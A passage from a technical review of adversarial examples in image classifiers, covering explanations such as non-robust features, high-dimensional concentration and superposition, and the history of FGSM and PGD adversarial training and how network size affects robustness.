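In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several replies. Goh (2019) pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that pushing an image towards "cat" may also make its visible features slightly more cat-like. When the labels are random, a network can learn from that faint signal, and Goh attributed at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy to it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this signal cannot explain the last row of the table, where the visible features point to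 the wrong label.

Nakkiran made the more basic objection that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran designed an attack to fool one CIFAR-10 network while ten others, trained from different random starting points, still classified the same image correctly. At a budget of 8/255, it fooled its target 98.6% of the time, almost as often as PGD (99.6%). But the examples fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, against 52.1% for PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with these examples. The new network scored 2.5% on the true labels, so it had learned nothing useful from the changes.

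The black and white squares show how such "bugs" can arise. Nakkiran gave 10% of the 10,000 training images the wrong label and trained an 18-layer network until it fitted 99.9% of them. Changing each pixel value by 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test image, although the simple linear classifier withstands changes 90 times as large. The network was robust after one pass through the data but became fragile as it fitted the wrong labels, which requires a function that changes steeply near those images.

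Engstrom and colleagues accepted all this but said they had never claimed that every adversarial example comes from useful features. They also noted that the examples that didn't transfer were the ones networks learned nothing from, which fits their account of transfer. The experiments support this more modest position. Standard attacks exploit predictive features, but removing all such features would not guarantee a robust network.

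### Distances in high-dimensional spaces

A network may also be fragile simply because it makes a few errors in a space where all points are close to each other. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) explored this with an artificial task in which a network must tell which of two concentric high-dimensional spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point lies on.

Suppose that the network misclassifies a small fraction μ of the inner sphere. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) cites the relevant theorem: among all regions of a given size, a single round cap has the fewest points within any given distance of it. Any other arrangement of the errors puts more of the sphere near a mistake. On a sphere with many dimensions, nearly all points lie close to the "equator" halfway between the cap and its opposite. The distance from a typical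 point to the cap is about

$$\frac{z_\mu}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where d is the number of dimensions and z_μ is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ.

With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 0.1%, z is 3.09 and the distance is about 0.14. Two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart, so a typical point is very close to an error even though the network gets 99.9% of points right. Reducing the error rate a thousandfold, to one in a million, increases the distance only to 0.21. Gilmer and colleagues found that trained networks came close to the theoretical limit, and concluded that on this dataset only a lower error rate could make them significantly more robust.

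However, the theorem assumes that the classifier makes errors, and this task can be solved without any. A rule that compares the input's length with 1.15 is always right and withstands any change shorter than 0.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) shows that a method can learn a near-perfect robust classifier from a modest number of examples. Points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart and points on the outer sphere about 1.84, so the method can link all pairs closer than a suitable threshold, which connects the inner points to each other and leaves the outer points isolated.

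The argument also depends on data being spread evenly over a high-dimensional surface, and photographs aren't. By the measures that Salvatore and colleagues used, photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions. On a 20-dimensional sphere, the distance for an error rate of 0.1% would be about two-thirds of the radius, which is no longer small. The results with the filtered images of Ilyas and colleagues are also hard to explain this way, since the images made networks more robust without changing the number of pixels.

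Some theorists study untrained networks, whose weights are random. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) extend this work to convolutional networks. An untrained network has learned no features, so its fragility must come from its architecture and the geometry of its inputs. Training could still remove that fragility or add to it.

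### Superposition

Researchers who study the internal workings of networks often describe a feature as a direction in a layer's activity. The layer's state h is then a sum of directions v_i, each multiplied by the strength a_i of its feature. A layer with m units has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. It can represent more features than that if their directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. To read off feature j, the network projects h onto v_j. With directions of length 1, it gets

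$$v_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are present at once. An attacker can activate many features faintly, choosing their signs so that their effects add up. If 200 features each have a strength of 0.05 and an overlap of 0.1 with the target, together they contribute 1.0, as much as a fully present feature. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear account, applied to overlapping features inside the network.

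In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed in small artificial networks, but they hesitated to say how much this matters in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the main cause of this vulnerability. They trained networks to represent 100 features with 20 units and then reconstruct them. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per unit, and in their comparison, the network trained without it had about twice as much interference.

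For real photographs, Gorton and Lewis had to measure superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to split a layer's activity into separate features, on 18-layer ImageNet networks. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. PGD examples also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images in the last stage of the network. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) object that something other than superposition might improve the reconstruction, and that nobody has tested the alternatives.

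Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, ran the most controlled tests. Their artificial networks had to identify an input's class after passing the input through a layer with fewer units than there were classes. They calculated the best attack from the overlaps between classes, and the attacks that PGD found pointed in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). When they gave the layer as many units as classes, the overlaps disappeared and all 1,000 attacks failed. Attacks also transferred better between networks with similar overlaps. The transfer rate was 5% between networks that had arranged their features differently and 98% between networks whose training data had forced them into nearly the same arrangement.

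The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer near the end of a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and trained the model on CIFAR-10. With two units in that layer, the overlaps predicted well how an attack would affect the classes it wasn't aimed at (a correlation of 0.89), but with ten units the correlation fell to 0.16. Yet Shi and colleagues report that robustness stayed low and roughly flat across the widths. Superposition can therefore cause adversarial examples, as Stevinson and colleagues conclude, but the wider transformers must have had some other weakness.

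### The dimension of a concept

Salvatore and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to how widely each class spreads in an ordinary network. The region for each class extends in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, so it passes close to almost every image.

They support the idea with a simplified model in which the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random image to the region includes the term (D − d)/6, which accounts for the directions in which the region has no extent. This term is 510 when d is 10 and 2 when d is 3,060. In their simulation, the whole squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50. But a squared distance of 50 is still a distance of about 7, while a budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, so the model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size.

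As expected, among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional classes, down to about 250 dimensions for the most robust networks. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the deer, dog and horse classes had 80 to 140 dimensions. When the researchers optimized random noise to fit these classes, it began to look like the animals, whereas noise optimized for ordinary networks still looks like noise. At the other extreme, a string of gibberish filled as many dimensions in CLIP as "a photo of a bedroom".

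A correlation across 18 networks can't show that lower dimension causes robustness, since adversarial training may produce both. The account also doesn't explain why ordinary training creates such high-dimensional classes.

### What the explanations imply about network size

The linear account links vulnerability to the number of pixel values, which doesn't change when a network gains parameters. However, the account does give network size a role in adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a linear model cannot keep its output constant around each training image and still give different images different labels. A network with a hidden layer can do both if the layer has enough units. Ordinary training doesn't require this, so extra units make robustness possible but don't ensure it.

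Ordinary training rewards fragile features as much as any others, whatever the network's size, so non-robust features give no reason to expect larger networks trained this way to be more robust. They also don't imply that larger networks must be less robust. Engstrom and colleagues note that overparametrized networks became robust when trained on the filtered images, so excess parameters can't be the whole cause of the vulnerability. Nakkiran's squares suggest one way size could hurt, since a network needs spare capacity to fit wrong labels.

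Concentration arguments depend on the error rate and the data, not on the size of the network. They allow a larger network to be slightly more robust, even without adversarial training, if it makes fewer errors. In the sphere example, reducing errors a thousandfold increased the distance to the nearest error by only half. The concept-dimension account does not address the effect of size, because Salvatore and colleagues compared networks that differed in training and architecture and did not vary size separately.

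Superposition gives a clearer reason to expect larger networks to be more robust: a wider layer can represent the same features with less overlap. Larger networks would lose this advantage if they used the extra width to store more features. Gorton and Lewis infer that a network of fixed size must give up some capacity to become robust. A network may also use less of its width than its size suggests. In one of Stevinson and colleagues' transformers, stronger weight decay reduced the effective dimension from 29 to 6 without changing the network's size. According to Shi and colleagues, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska and colleagues, 2025) found that adversarial training reduced the number of features when the task was hard or capacity was short, but increased it when the network had ample capacity for a simple task.

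Only *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) tries to explain why larger networks are often more robust. In its simplified model, many stored examples together keep the network at the right answer, and the most effective attack adds one of them to the input. The more examples the network stores, the less effect any one of them has. The paper suggests that gradient attacks on deep networks may work in a similar way, by adding features stored in the weights.

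## What did the first adversarial training show about network size?

The earliest defences trained networks on adversarial examples, and researchers soon noticed that this worked better in larger networks. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had to widen their network to get their best results. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) reported in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that robustness kept rising as they widened an ImageNet classifier. But both groups trained against attacks that take a single gradient step. A network can learn to defeat such attacks without becoming robust, and larger networks may simply be better at doing so.

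### A pool of adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues first tried adversarial training in the same paper that reported adversarial examples. They trained an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units on the ordinary digits plus a pool of adversarial ones, and they kept replacing a random part of the pool with new examples made against the current network. The test error fell below 1.2%. Networks of this size reached 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them.

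These are error rates on unaltered digits. Szegedy and colleagues wanted better generalization and gave no figure for how well the new network resisted attack. They saw an improvement only when they attacked the outputs of each layer and trained the layers above on the altered outputs. Altering the outputs of the higher layers seemed to help much more than altering the image.

The method was too slow to take further, because every new example required another L-BFGS search.

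### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a formula, which applies the sign change for linear classifiers to the gradient of the loss J:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

This takes one gradient computation per image. In the best-known demonstration, the ImageNet network GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change of about one brightness level per pixel value, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

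With examples this cheap, they could train on fresh ones at every step. They minimized a weighted average of the loss on the clean image and the loss on its adversarial version:

$$\tilde J(\theta,x,y) = \alpha\,J(\theta,x,y) + (1-\alpha)\,J(\theta,\,x_{\text{adv}},\,y), \qquad \alpha = 0.5.$$

The even split was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they tried no other.

Suppose the next training image is a handwritten 3 and ε is 0.25. The network classifies the clean digit, which gives the first loss. The training program then computes how this loss changes with each of the 784 pixel values. A pixel at 0.60 rises to 0.85 if increasing it would raise the loss and falls to 0.35 if increasing it would lower the loss, however slight the effect. The network classifies the altered digit, still labeled 3, which gives the second loss. The program averages the two losses, computes the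 gradient with respect to the parameters and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the average. Because this changes the network, the program computes a new alteration the next time it uses the same image. Each step takes roughly twice as much computation as an ordinary training step.

The update treats the altered digit as fixed. The sign function is flat except for a jump at zero, so its derivative can't be used to calculate how the attack would change with the parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried attacks without this limitation, but training on them improved clean accuracy much less.

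### Goodfellow's wider network

Goodfellow and colleagues started with a maxout network of 240 units per layer, trained with dropout. Adversarial training reduced its clean test error from 0.94% to 0.84%, but the network still misclassified some adversarial versions of its own training digits. The researchers therefore widened each layer to 1,600 units, which multiplied the number of weights between neighbouring hidden layers by about 44.

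They also changed the rule for ending training. The original rule ended it once the error on held-out clean digits had not fallen for 100 passes through the data. That error levelled off early, while the error on held-out adversarial digits was still changing, so they used the adversarial error instead.

| Units per layer | Clean test error, ordinary training | Clean test error, adversarial training |
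|---|---|---|
| 240 | 0.94% | 0.84% |
| 1,600 | 1.14% | 0.78% (mean of five runs) |

The wider network overfitted under ordinary training and did slightly worse than the narrow one, but it did better under adversarial training. The advantage was small, about 6 of the 10,000 test digits, and the new stopping rule may have contributed to it. The worst of the five wide runs beat the narrow network by only one digit.

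The effect on robustness was much larger. For the same kind of network, adversarial training cut the error rate on FGSM examples at ε = 0.25 from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with two kinds of random noise of the same size made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an example, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

This experiment shows that a wide network can learn to resist FGSM. But Goodfellow and colleagues give no FGSM error for the 240-unit network after adversarial training, so their result doesn't show how much of the drop from 89.4% to 17.9% a narrow network would have achieved.

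### Why capacity should matter

Goodfellow and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect that size would matter, and a linear classifier shows it most clearly. Take two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and call m = y(w·x + b) the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right. Logistic regression minimizes log(1 + e^(−m)). The FGSM change reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁, so adversarial training minimizes

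$$\log\!\big(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - m}\big).$$

The attacker reduces the margin of every image by the same amount. Halving all the weights halves both this reduction and the original margin, so the classifier can only improve by moving weight towards the most informative pixels. If it already fits the clean data poorly, adversarial training makes the fit worse.

A network with enough hidden units can keep its output nearly constant around each training image. Goodfellow and colleagues based this claim on the universal approximation theorem, under which a network with one wide enough hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. They concluded that adversarial training brings a clear benefit only if the network has enough capacity to become resistant.

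They found some support for this when they altered the outputs of hidden layers instead of the image. The last hidden layer is followed only by a softmax classifier, which is as limited as any other linear model. As they expected, attacking the last hidden layer during training led to underfitting, and their best results with hidden-layer attacks never involved attacking that layer.

The theorem doesn't specify how many units are enough or guarantee that training will find the right weights, as Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged. It rules out models with no hidden layer, but it can't be used to predict whether 1,600 units should do better than 240.

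### Scaling up to ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues were the first to test the effect of network size systematically. They trained Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet photographs, on 50 machines. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with adversarial versions and gave each of these a weight of 0.3, so the adversarial half contributed about 23% of the loss. Using more adversarial images per batch improved robustness little and lowered accuracy on clean images by up to another percentage point.

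They measured ε in brightness levels, so ε = 16 means 16/255, four times the limit now usual for ImageNet. They chose a random ε between 0 and 16 for each training image, because a network trained at one fixed ε became robust only to changes of exactly that size.

Their main attack was a variant of FGSM. It takes one step towards the label that the network considers least likely, y_LL, instead of away from the correct one:

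$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big).$$

They first made the network deeper by adding two of the layer blocks that make up Inception v3. The table gives accuracy on the 50,000 held-out images, both clean and under the one-step attack.

| Network | Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
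| Inception v3 | Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Deeper network | Ordinary | 78.7% | 33.5% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 31.6% |
| Deeper network | Adversarial | 78.1% | 75.4% | 75.7% | 75.6% | 74.4% |

Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the deeper network benefits more from adversarial training. The deeper network lost less clean accuracy (0.6 points against 0.8), and at ε = 2 its adversarial accuracy was 2.7 points below its clean accuracy, compared with 4.1 points for the original. But adversarial training added slightly fewer points of adversarial accuracy to the deeper network at every budget, for example 41.9 against 42.7 at ε = 2. The extra depth added 2.1 to 2.8 points under ordinary training and only 0.5 to 1.9 points under adversarial training. These figures suggest that depth helped a little under both kinds of training, which is different from making adversarial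 training work better.

Adding blocks changes many features of a network at once, so Kurakin and colleagues then varied only the width. They multiplied the number of filters in every convolution by a factor ρ between 0.5 and 2, which gave the networks between about a quarter and four times the usual number of parameters. For each ρ, they trained one network with adversarial examples and one without.

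Wider networks were also more accurate on clean images, which would raise their adversarial accuracy even if the attack reduced every network's accuracy by the same proportion. To account for this, Kurakin and colleagues divided adversarial accuracy by clean accuracy. A ratio of 1 would mean the attack had no effect on accuracy. The adversarially trained Inception v3 in the table has a ratio of 73.9/77.6, or 0.95, at ε = 16.

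The two kinds of training gave different results:

- **With adversarial training,** the ratio rose steadily with width. At twice the normal width it approached 1 for one-step attacks, and the networks never became large enough for the researchers to see where the rise would end.
- **With ordinary training,** the ratio was highest at an intermediate width. Networks that were either wider or narrower than this were less robust. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that the widest ones had begun to overfit in some respect.

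This was the first direct evidence that the effect of size depends on training. It came from one network per setting, and its value depends on how well a one-step attack measures robustness.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues found the first problem with one-step attacks when they used FGSM for both training and testing. The network was more accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones, classifying 88.7% correctly at ε = 8 compared with 76.6% of clean images.

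They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to calculate how to change the image, and the change is so simple that the network can learn to infer the label from the pattern of added and subtracted values. By their definition, a label leaks when the network correctly classifies an adversarial example built with the true label but misclassifies one built from the same image without that label.

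The effect disappeared with attacks that do not use the true label, such as the step towards the least likely label, and with many-step attacks, whose changes are harder to predict. They recommended testing robustness with a method other than FGSM, or at least replacing the true label in FGSM with the network's own prediction.

Goodfellow's earlier results largely hold despite this discovery. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the adversarially trained MNIST network and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits at ε = 0.3, far too few to explain the fall in error from 89.4% to 17.9%.

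He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, later tested the explanation directly. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM until it classified 99.3% of FGSM examples correctly, but only 75.9% of clean images and 0.1% of PGD examples. To find out what such networks responded to, they assigned each image a random label and computed the FGSM change for that label. If a network's answers depended on the original image, they would match the random labels at most 10% of the time. They matched up to about 40% of the time for a network trained at 8/255, and over 90% for one trained at 16/255. Much of the 8/255 network's response to the FGSM pattern depended on a single channel in its first layer. Removing that channel reduced its accuracy on FGSM examples from 99.3% to 13.0% but hardly changed its clean accuracy.

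### Failure against many-step attacks

Avoiding the true label did not make Kurakin's networks robust. The researchers also tested them with two many-step attacks, which change each pixel value by one level per step (20 steps for ε = 16) and keep the total change within ε. One, the basic iterative attack, repeats FGSM and closely resembles PGD. The other repeats the step towards the least likely label.

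| Attack | Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative least-likely | Ordinary | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative least-likely | Adversarial | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative | Ordinary | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Basic iterative | Adversarial | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

At ε = 16, the adversarially trained network classified 73.9% of images correctly under the one-step attack but only 1.5% under the iterative version of the same attack. Against the basic iterative attack, it was slightly less accurate than the network with no defence.

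The one-step results already gave reason to doubt the strength of the attack. The accuracy of the adversarially trained Inception v3 rose from 73.5% at ε = 2 to 74.5% at ε = 8. An attacker with the larger budget can still make any of the smaller changes, so an effective attack would have reduced accuracy at least as much at ε = 8 as at ε = 2.

Kurakin and colleagues thought the network might still be safe from attackers who lack access to its parameters. The network could resist one-step examples, and examples from many-step attacks transferred poorly between their networks. At ε = 16, only 13% to 15% of the iterative least-likely examples that fooled one copy of Inception v3 also fooled a second copy, compared with 56% to 58% for FGSM.

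Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, retested the same network and found that it did not reliably resist one-step examples. These fooled it 26.6% of the time when computed from its own gradients and 36.3% of the time when made for a different network, Inception v4. An attacker therefore did better without access to the network's parameters than with it, which is a standard sign of gradient masking. Goodfellow's MNIST network had shown a weaker version of this sign, with 19.6% error on examples made for an undefended network and 17.9% on examples made for itself.

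They then got around the defence with a simple attack that used half the budget on a step in a random direction and the other half on a gradient step from the new position. This raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8% with the same total budget. Two gradient steps raised it to only 58.3%, so a random first step helped the attacker more than one that followed the gradient.

Tramèr and colleagues explain this by looking at what one-step training rewards. It asks for a low loss on the particular image that the one-step attack produces, and a sufficiently flexible network can achieve this in two ways:

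1. The loss is low everywhere within the budget. The network is then robust.
2. The loss is low at the point that the attack reaches and high elsewhere. The network has then made the attack weak.

The second solution requires the loss to curve sharply close to each image, so that the local gradient points away from the most damaging changes. Measurements on Kurakin's network fit this description. The average cosine similarity between the one-step change and a many-step change was 0.13 for an ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's gradients were larger on average, but they pointed in directions that were unhelpful to an attacker.

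To fix this, Tramèr and colleagues computed some of the adversarial training examples on other networks that they had already trained, since the new network cannot weaken attacks based on those networks' gradients. For Inception v3, the highest error rate from any transferred attack fell from 40.8% to about 34%. White-box attacks with several steps, or with a random first step, remained about as effective as before.

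### The evidence on size after these failures

The solution that only weakens the attack also needs capacity, because the network has to shape its loss surface around many images. Tramèr and colleagues say that this solution is available to models with "high expressive power". When Kurakin's widest networks reached an accuracy ratio close to 1 against one-step attacks, they may have become more robust, or they may have become better at misdirecting a single gradient step. The ratio doesn't show which, and the network that Tramèr and colleagues retested had clearly learned to misdirect the step to a large extent.

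The many-step tests are better evidence. Kurakin and colleagues report that, under adversarial training, robustness to these attacks also tended to rise with width, but there were exceptions and no network had a ratio close to 1. At the normal width, the ratio for the strongest attack at ε = 16 was about 0.02. Even a clear rise from that level could leave a network with almost no robustness. Many-step attacks also follow gradients, and they can fail in ways that make wide networks look more robust. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) found that correcting these failures cut one wide network's lead from 10.14 points to 0.41.

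In the same retest, Tramèr and colleagues adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, a larger network of a different design, in the same way. The attack with a random first step fooled it 37.5% of the time, compared with 64.8% for Inception v3. But the larger network was also harder to fool after ordinary training, with an error rate of 56.3% against 80.0%, and the two architectures differ in more than their number of parameters, so it is hard to isolate the effect of size.

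Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on many-step examples, which would have ruled out the easy solution. This took a lot of computation, made the network no more robust and reduced its clean accuracy. They suggested that resisting such a large class of inputs might take a much larger network, but they had not tested one.

*Fast is better than free* (2020) later showed that one-step training can produce real robustness if each attack starts from a random point within the budget and training stops in time. The paper also coined the term "catastrophic overfitting" for a sudden collapse in robustness to many-step attacks while the network continues to resist the one-step attack. In an example from *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in one pass through the CIFAR-10 training data.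 Pan prevents the collapse by keeping a running average of the weights and returning to it whenever robustness on held-out images drops. With some changes to the loss, this method reaches 50.45% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, the best result so far for one-step methods on CIFAR-10.

*Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the collapse is harder to prevent in larger networks because they overfit more easily. Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) had the same difficulty in *ZeroGrad*. Their method leaves unchanged the pixel values with the smallest gradient entries, whose signs flip most easily from one update to the next. They had to exclude 35% of the values for an 18-layer network and 45% for a WideResNet-34 with layers ten times the basic width.

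Once they had prevented the collapse, however, the larger network was more robust. After 52 passes each through the CIFAR-10 data, the larger network reached 49.20% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, and the smaller one reached 47.79%. A second method from the same paper gave 49.25% for the larger network and 48.06% for the smaller. The gain of 1.2 to 1.4 points is modest for a network that took about five times as long to train, but here the attack used for testing was much stronger than the one used for training.

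## How did Madry and colleagues train robust networks, and why did size matter?

Kurakin and colleagues gained no robustness by training on many-step examples, and they suspected that resisting such attacks would take a much larger network. The next year, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this kind of training work on smaller images. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), they trained networks only on examples from projected gradient descent (PGD). Under the group's strongest attacks, the networks still classified 89.3% of MNIST digits and 45.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The group also concluded that a robust network has to be larger than a merely accurate one. Their MNIST experiments support this strongly, but on CIFAR-10 a network ten times as wide was only slightly more robust.

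### The min-max objective

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss L over images x and labels y from some distribution 𝒟, in which adversarial examples almost never occur. Mądry and colleagues therefore began by fixing what the attacker may do. They defined a set S of allowed changes, here every change δ with an ℓ∞ norm of at most ε, and replaced the loss at each image with the highest loss that any allowed change can cause:

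$$\min_{\theta}\ \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which varies δ while the parameters θ stay fixed. The outer minimization is the training, which looks for parameters that keep the loss low even under the best attack. The attacker chooses δ knowing θ, so the objective describes a white-box attack. Problems of this form have been studied in statistics and optimization since Abraham Wald's work around 1940.

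A low value of ρ would guarantee robustness against every attack within the budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet. If the cross-entropy loss at an image stays below ln 2 (about 0.69) for every allowed change, the correct label's probability stays above one half and no allowed change can alter the answer. But the guarantee requires the true maximum loss, and any real attack gives only a lower bound on it.

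Earlier attacks such as FGSM are rough solutions of the inner problem. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the adversarial loss with the loss on the clean image, while Madry and colleagues used the adversarial loss alone. In principle, leaving out the clean loss sacrifices nothing, because the allowed changes include no change at all, so the inner maximum can never be lower than the clean loss.

Maximizing cross-entropy can lead the attacker to the wrong image, though. Cevher (2023), in the lecture course *Mathematics of Data*, gives an example with four labels, where the correct one is "dog". One altered image gets probabilities of 0.49 for dog and 0.51 for cat, so the network misclassifies it, with a loss of 0.71. Another gets 0.26 for dog and slightly less for each of the other three labels, so the network still classifies it correctly, even though the loss is higher, at 1.35. An attacker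 who maximizes cross-entropy would pick the second image, and the attack would fail.

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, propose giving the attacker and the network different goals. The attacker maximizes the amount by which a wrong label's logit exceeds the correct label's, while training still minimizes cross-entropy. Cevher presents results for CIFAR-10 with ten attack steps in training. Under a stronger version of PGD, the best network from the new method had 44.3% accuracy, and the best from the old method had 44.4%. The new method mainly helped late in training, when it avoided robust overfitting.

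### The attack and the training loop

PGD repeats a small sign step and, after each one, returns the image to the allowed region:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which finds the closest point in the allowed region. For an ℓ∞ budget, this just means cutting off each pixel value at ε above or below its original value. Suppose that a pixel's red value is 120, the budget is 8 levels and the attack starts at 125. If a higher value raises the loss, a step of 2 takes it to 127. The next step would take it to 129, so the projection puts it back to 128, where it stays unless the sign of the gradient changes. (The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" is a misnomer, as Cevher points out. The name makes sense only if the attacker minimizes the negative of the loss.)

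Unlike FGSM, PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can follow a curved loss surface. It also starts from a random point within the budget, so a network can't become robust to it by distorting the loss surface only at the original image, as some networks had learned to do in one-step training.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 8 levels out of 255. The loop runs as follows:

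1. Take a batch of training images with their labels, and randomly crop and flip the images.
2. Add a random amount between −8 and 8 to each pixel value.
3. With the parameters fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
4. Move each pixel value by 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss, then bring it back to within 8 levels of its original value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the attack has taken seven steps.
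6. Treating the altered images as fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters.
7. Change the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and return to step 1 with a new batch.

The attack needs seven gradient computations and the update needs one, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual. Seven steps of 2 levels cover 14 of the 16 levels between the lowest and highest allowed values, so the attack can reach either end from almost any starting point. For MNIST, the group used 40 steps of 0.01, with a limit of 0.3 on the change to each pixel. They ran the attack only once per image in each pass through the data, because the image would get a new random start in the next pass.

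### How well PGD solves the inner problem

The loss of a deep network has many local maxima within the budget, and PGD might stop at one where the loss is far from its highest. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and plotted the final losses for five images from each dataset. For each image and network, the losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They were also much lower on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones.

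The runs ended at different points. These points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the changes were nearly at right angles to one another. On a straight line between two of these points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The loss therefore appears to have many separate peaks of nearly equal height, and one run of PGD does about as well as the best of thousands.

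The researchers conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist all such "first-order" attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where a system only has to withstand attackers with a realistic amount of computing time.

Madry and colleagues acknowledged that a much higher isolated peak in the loss could still exist. The runs could also agree closely because misleading gradients made the attack fail in much the same way from every starting point. Telling these cases apart requires different attacks. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the networks that the group had released, robust accuracy fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST. The conjecture held up well on CIFAR-10, where the best single attack was a gradient attack. On MNIST, however, random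 search without gradients reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while the best gradient attack reduced it only to 90.57%, which is a mild sign of gradient masking.

Researchers disagreed about whether the method masks gradients in general. Athalye and colleagues believed it does not, and noted that the original paper already included all of their tests for masking. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that it does, partly because a network trained this way on artificial two-dimensional data had erratic gradients. On CIFAR-10, the small drop under AutoAttack suggests any masking has little effect on the measured robustness.

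The strength of the training attack matters. Athalye and colleagues tested a network that converts each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. Its developers had adversarially trained it with an attack adapted to this encoding. It kept 80% accuracy against that attack but only 30% against a stronger one. The network from Mądry's group, which has no such encoding, kept 47%.

### What Danskin's theorem allows

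Step 6 of the training loop treats the altered image as fixed, although a change in the parameters also changes which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization from the 1960s, explains when this is legitimate. Write the worst-case loss at one image as

$$\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

A small change in θ affects φ in two ways: it changes the loss at the current worst alteration δ*, and it may move the worst alteration elsewhere. The second effect is negligible for very small changes in θ, because δ* was already the attacker's best choice and moving slightly away from it gains almost nothing. If δ* is the only maximizer, then

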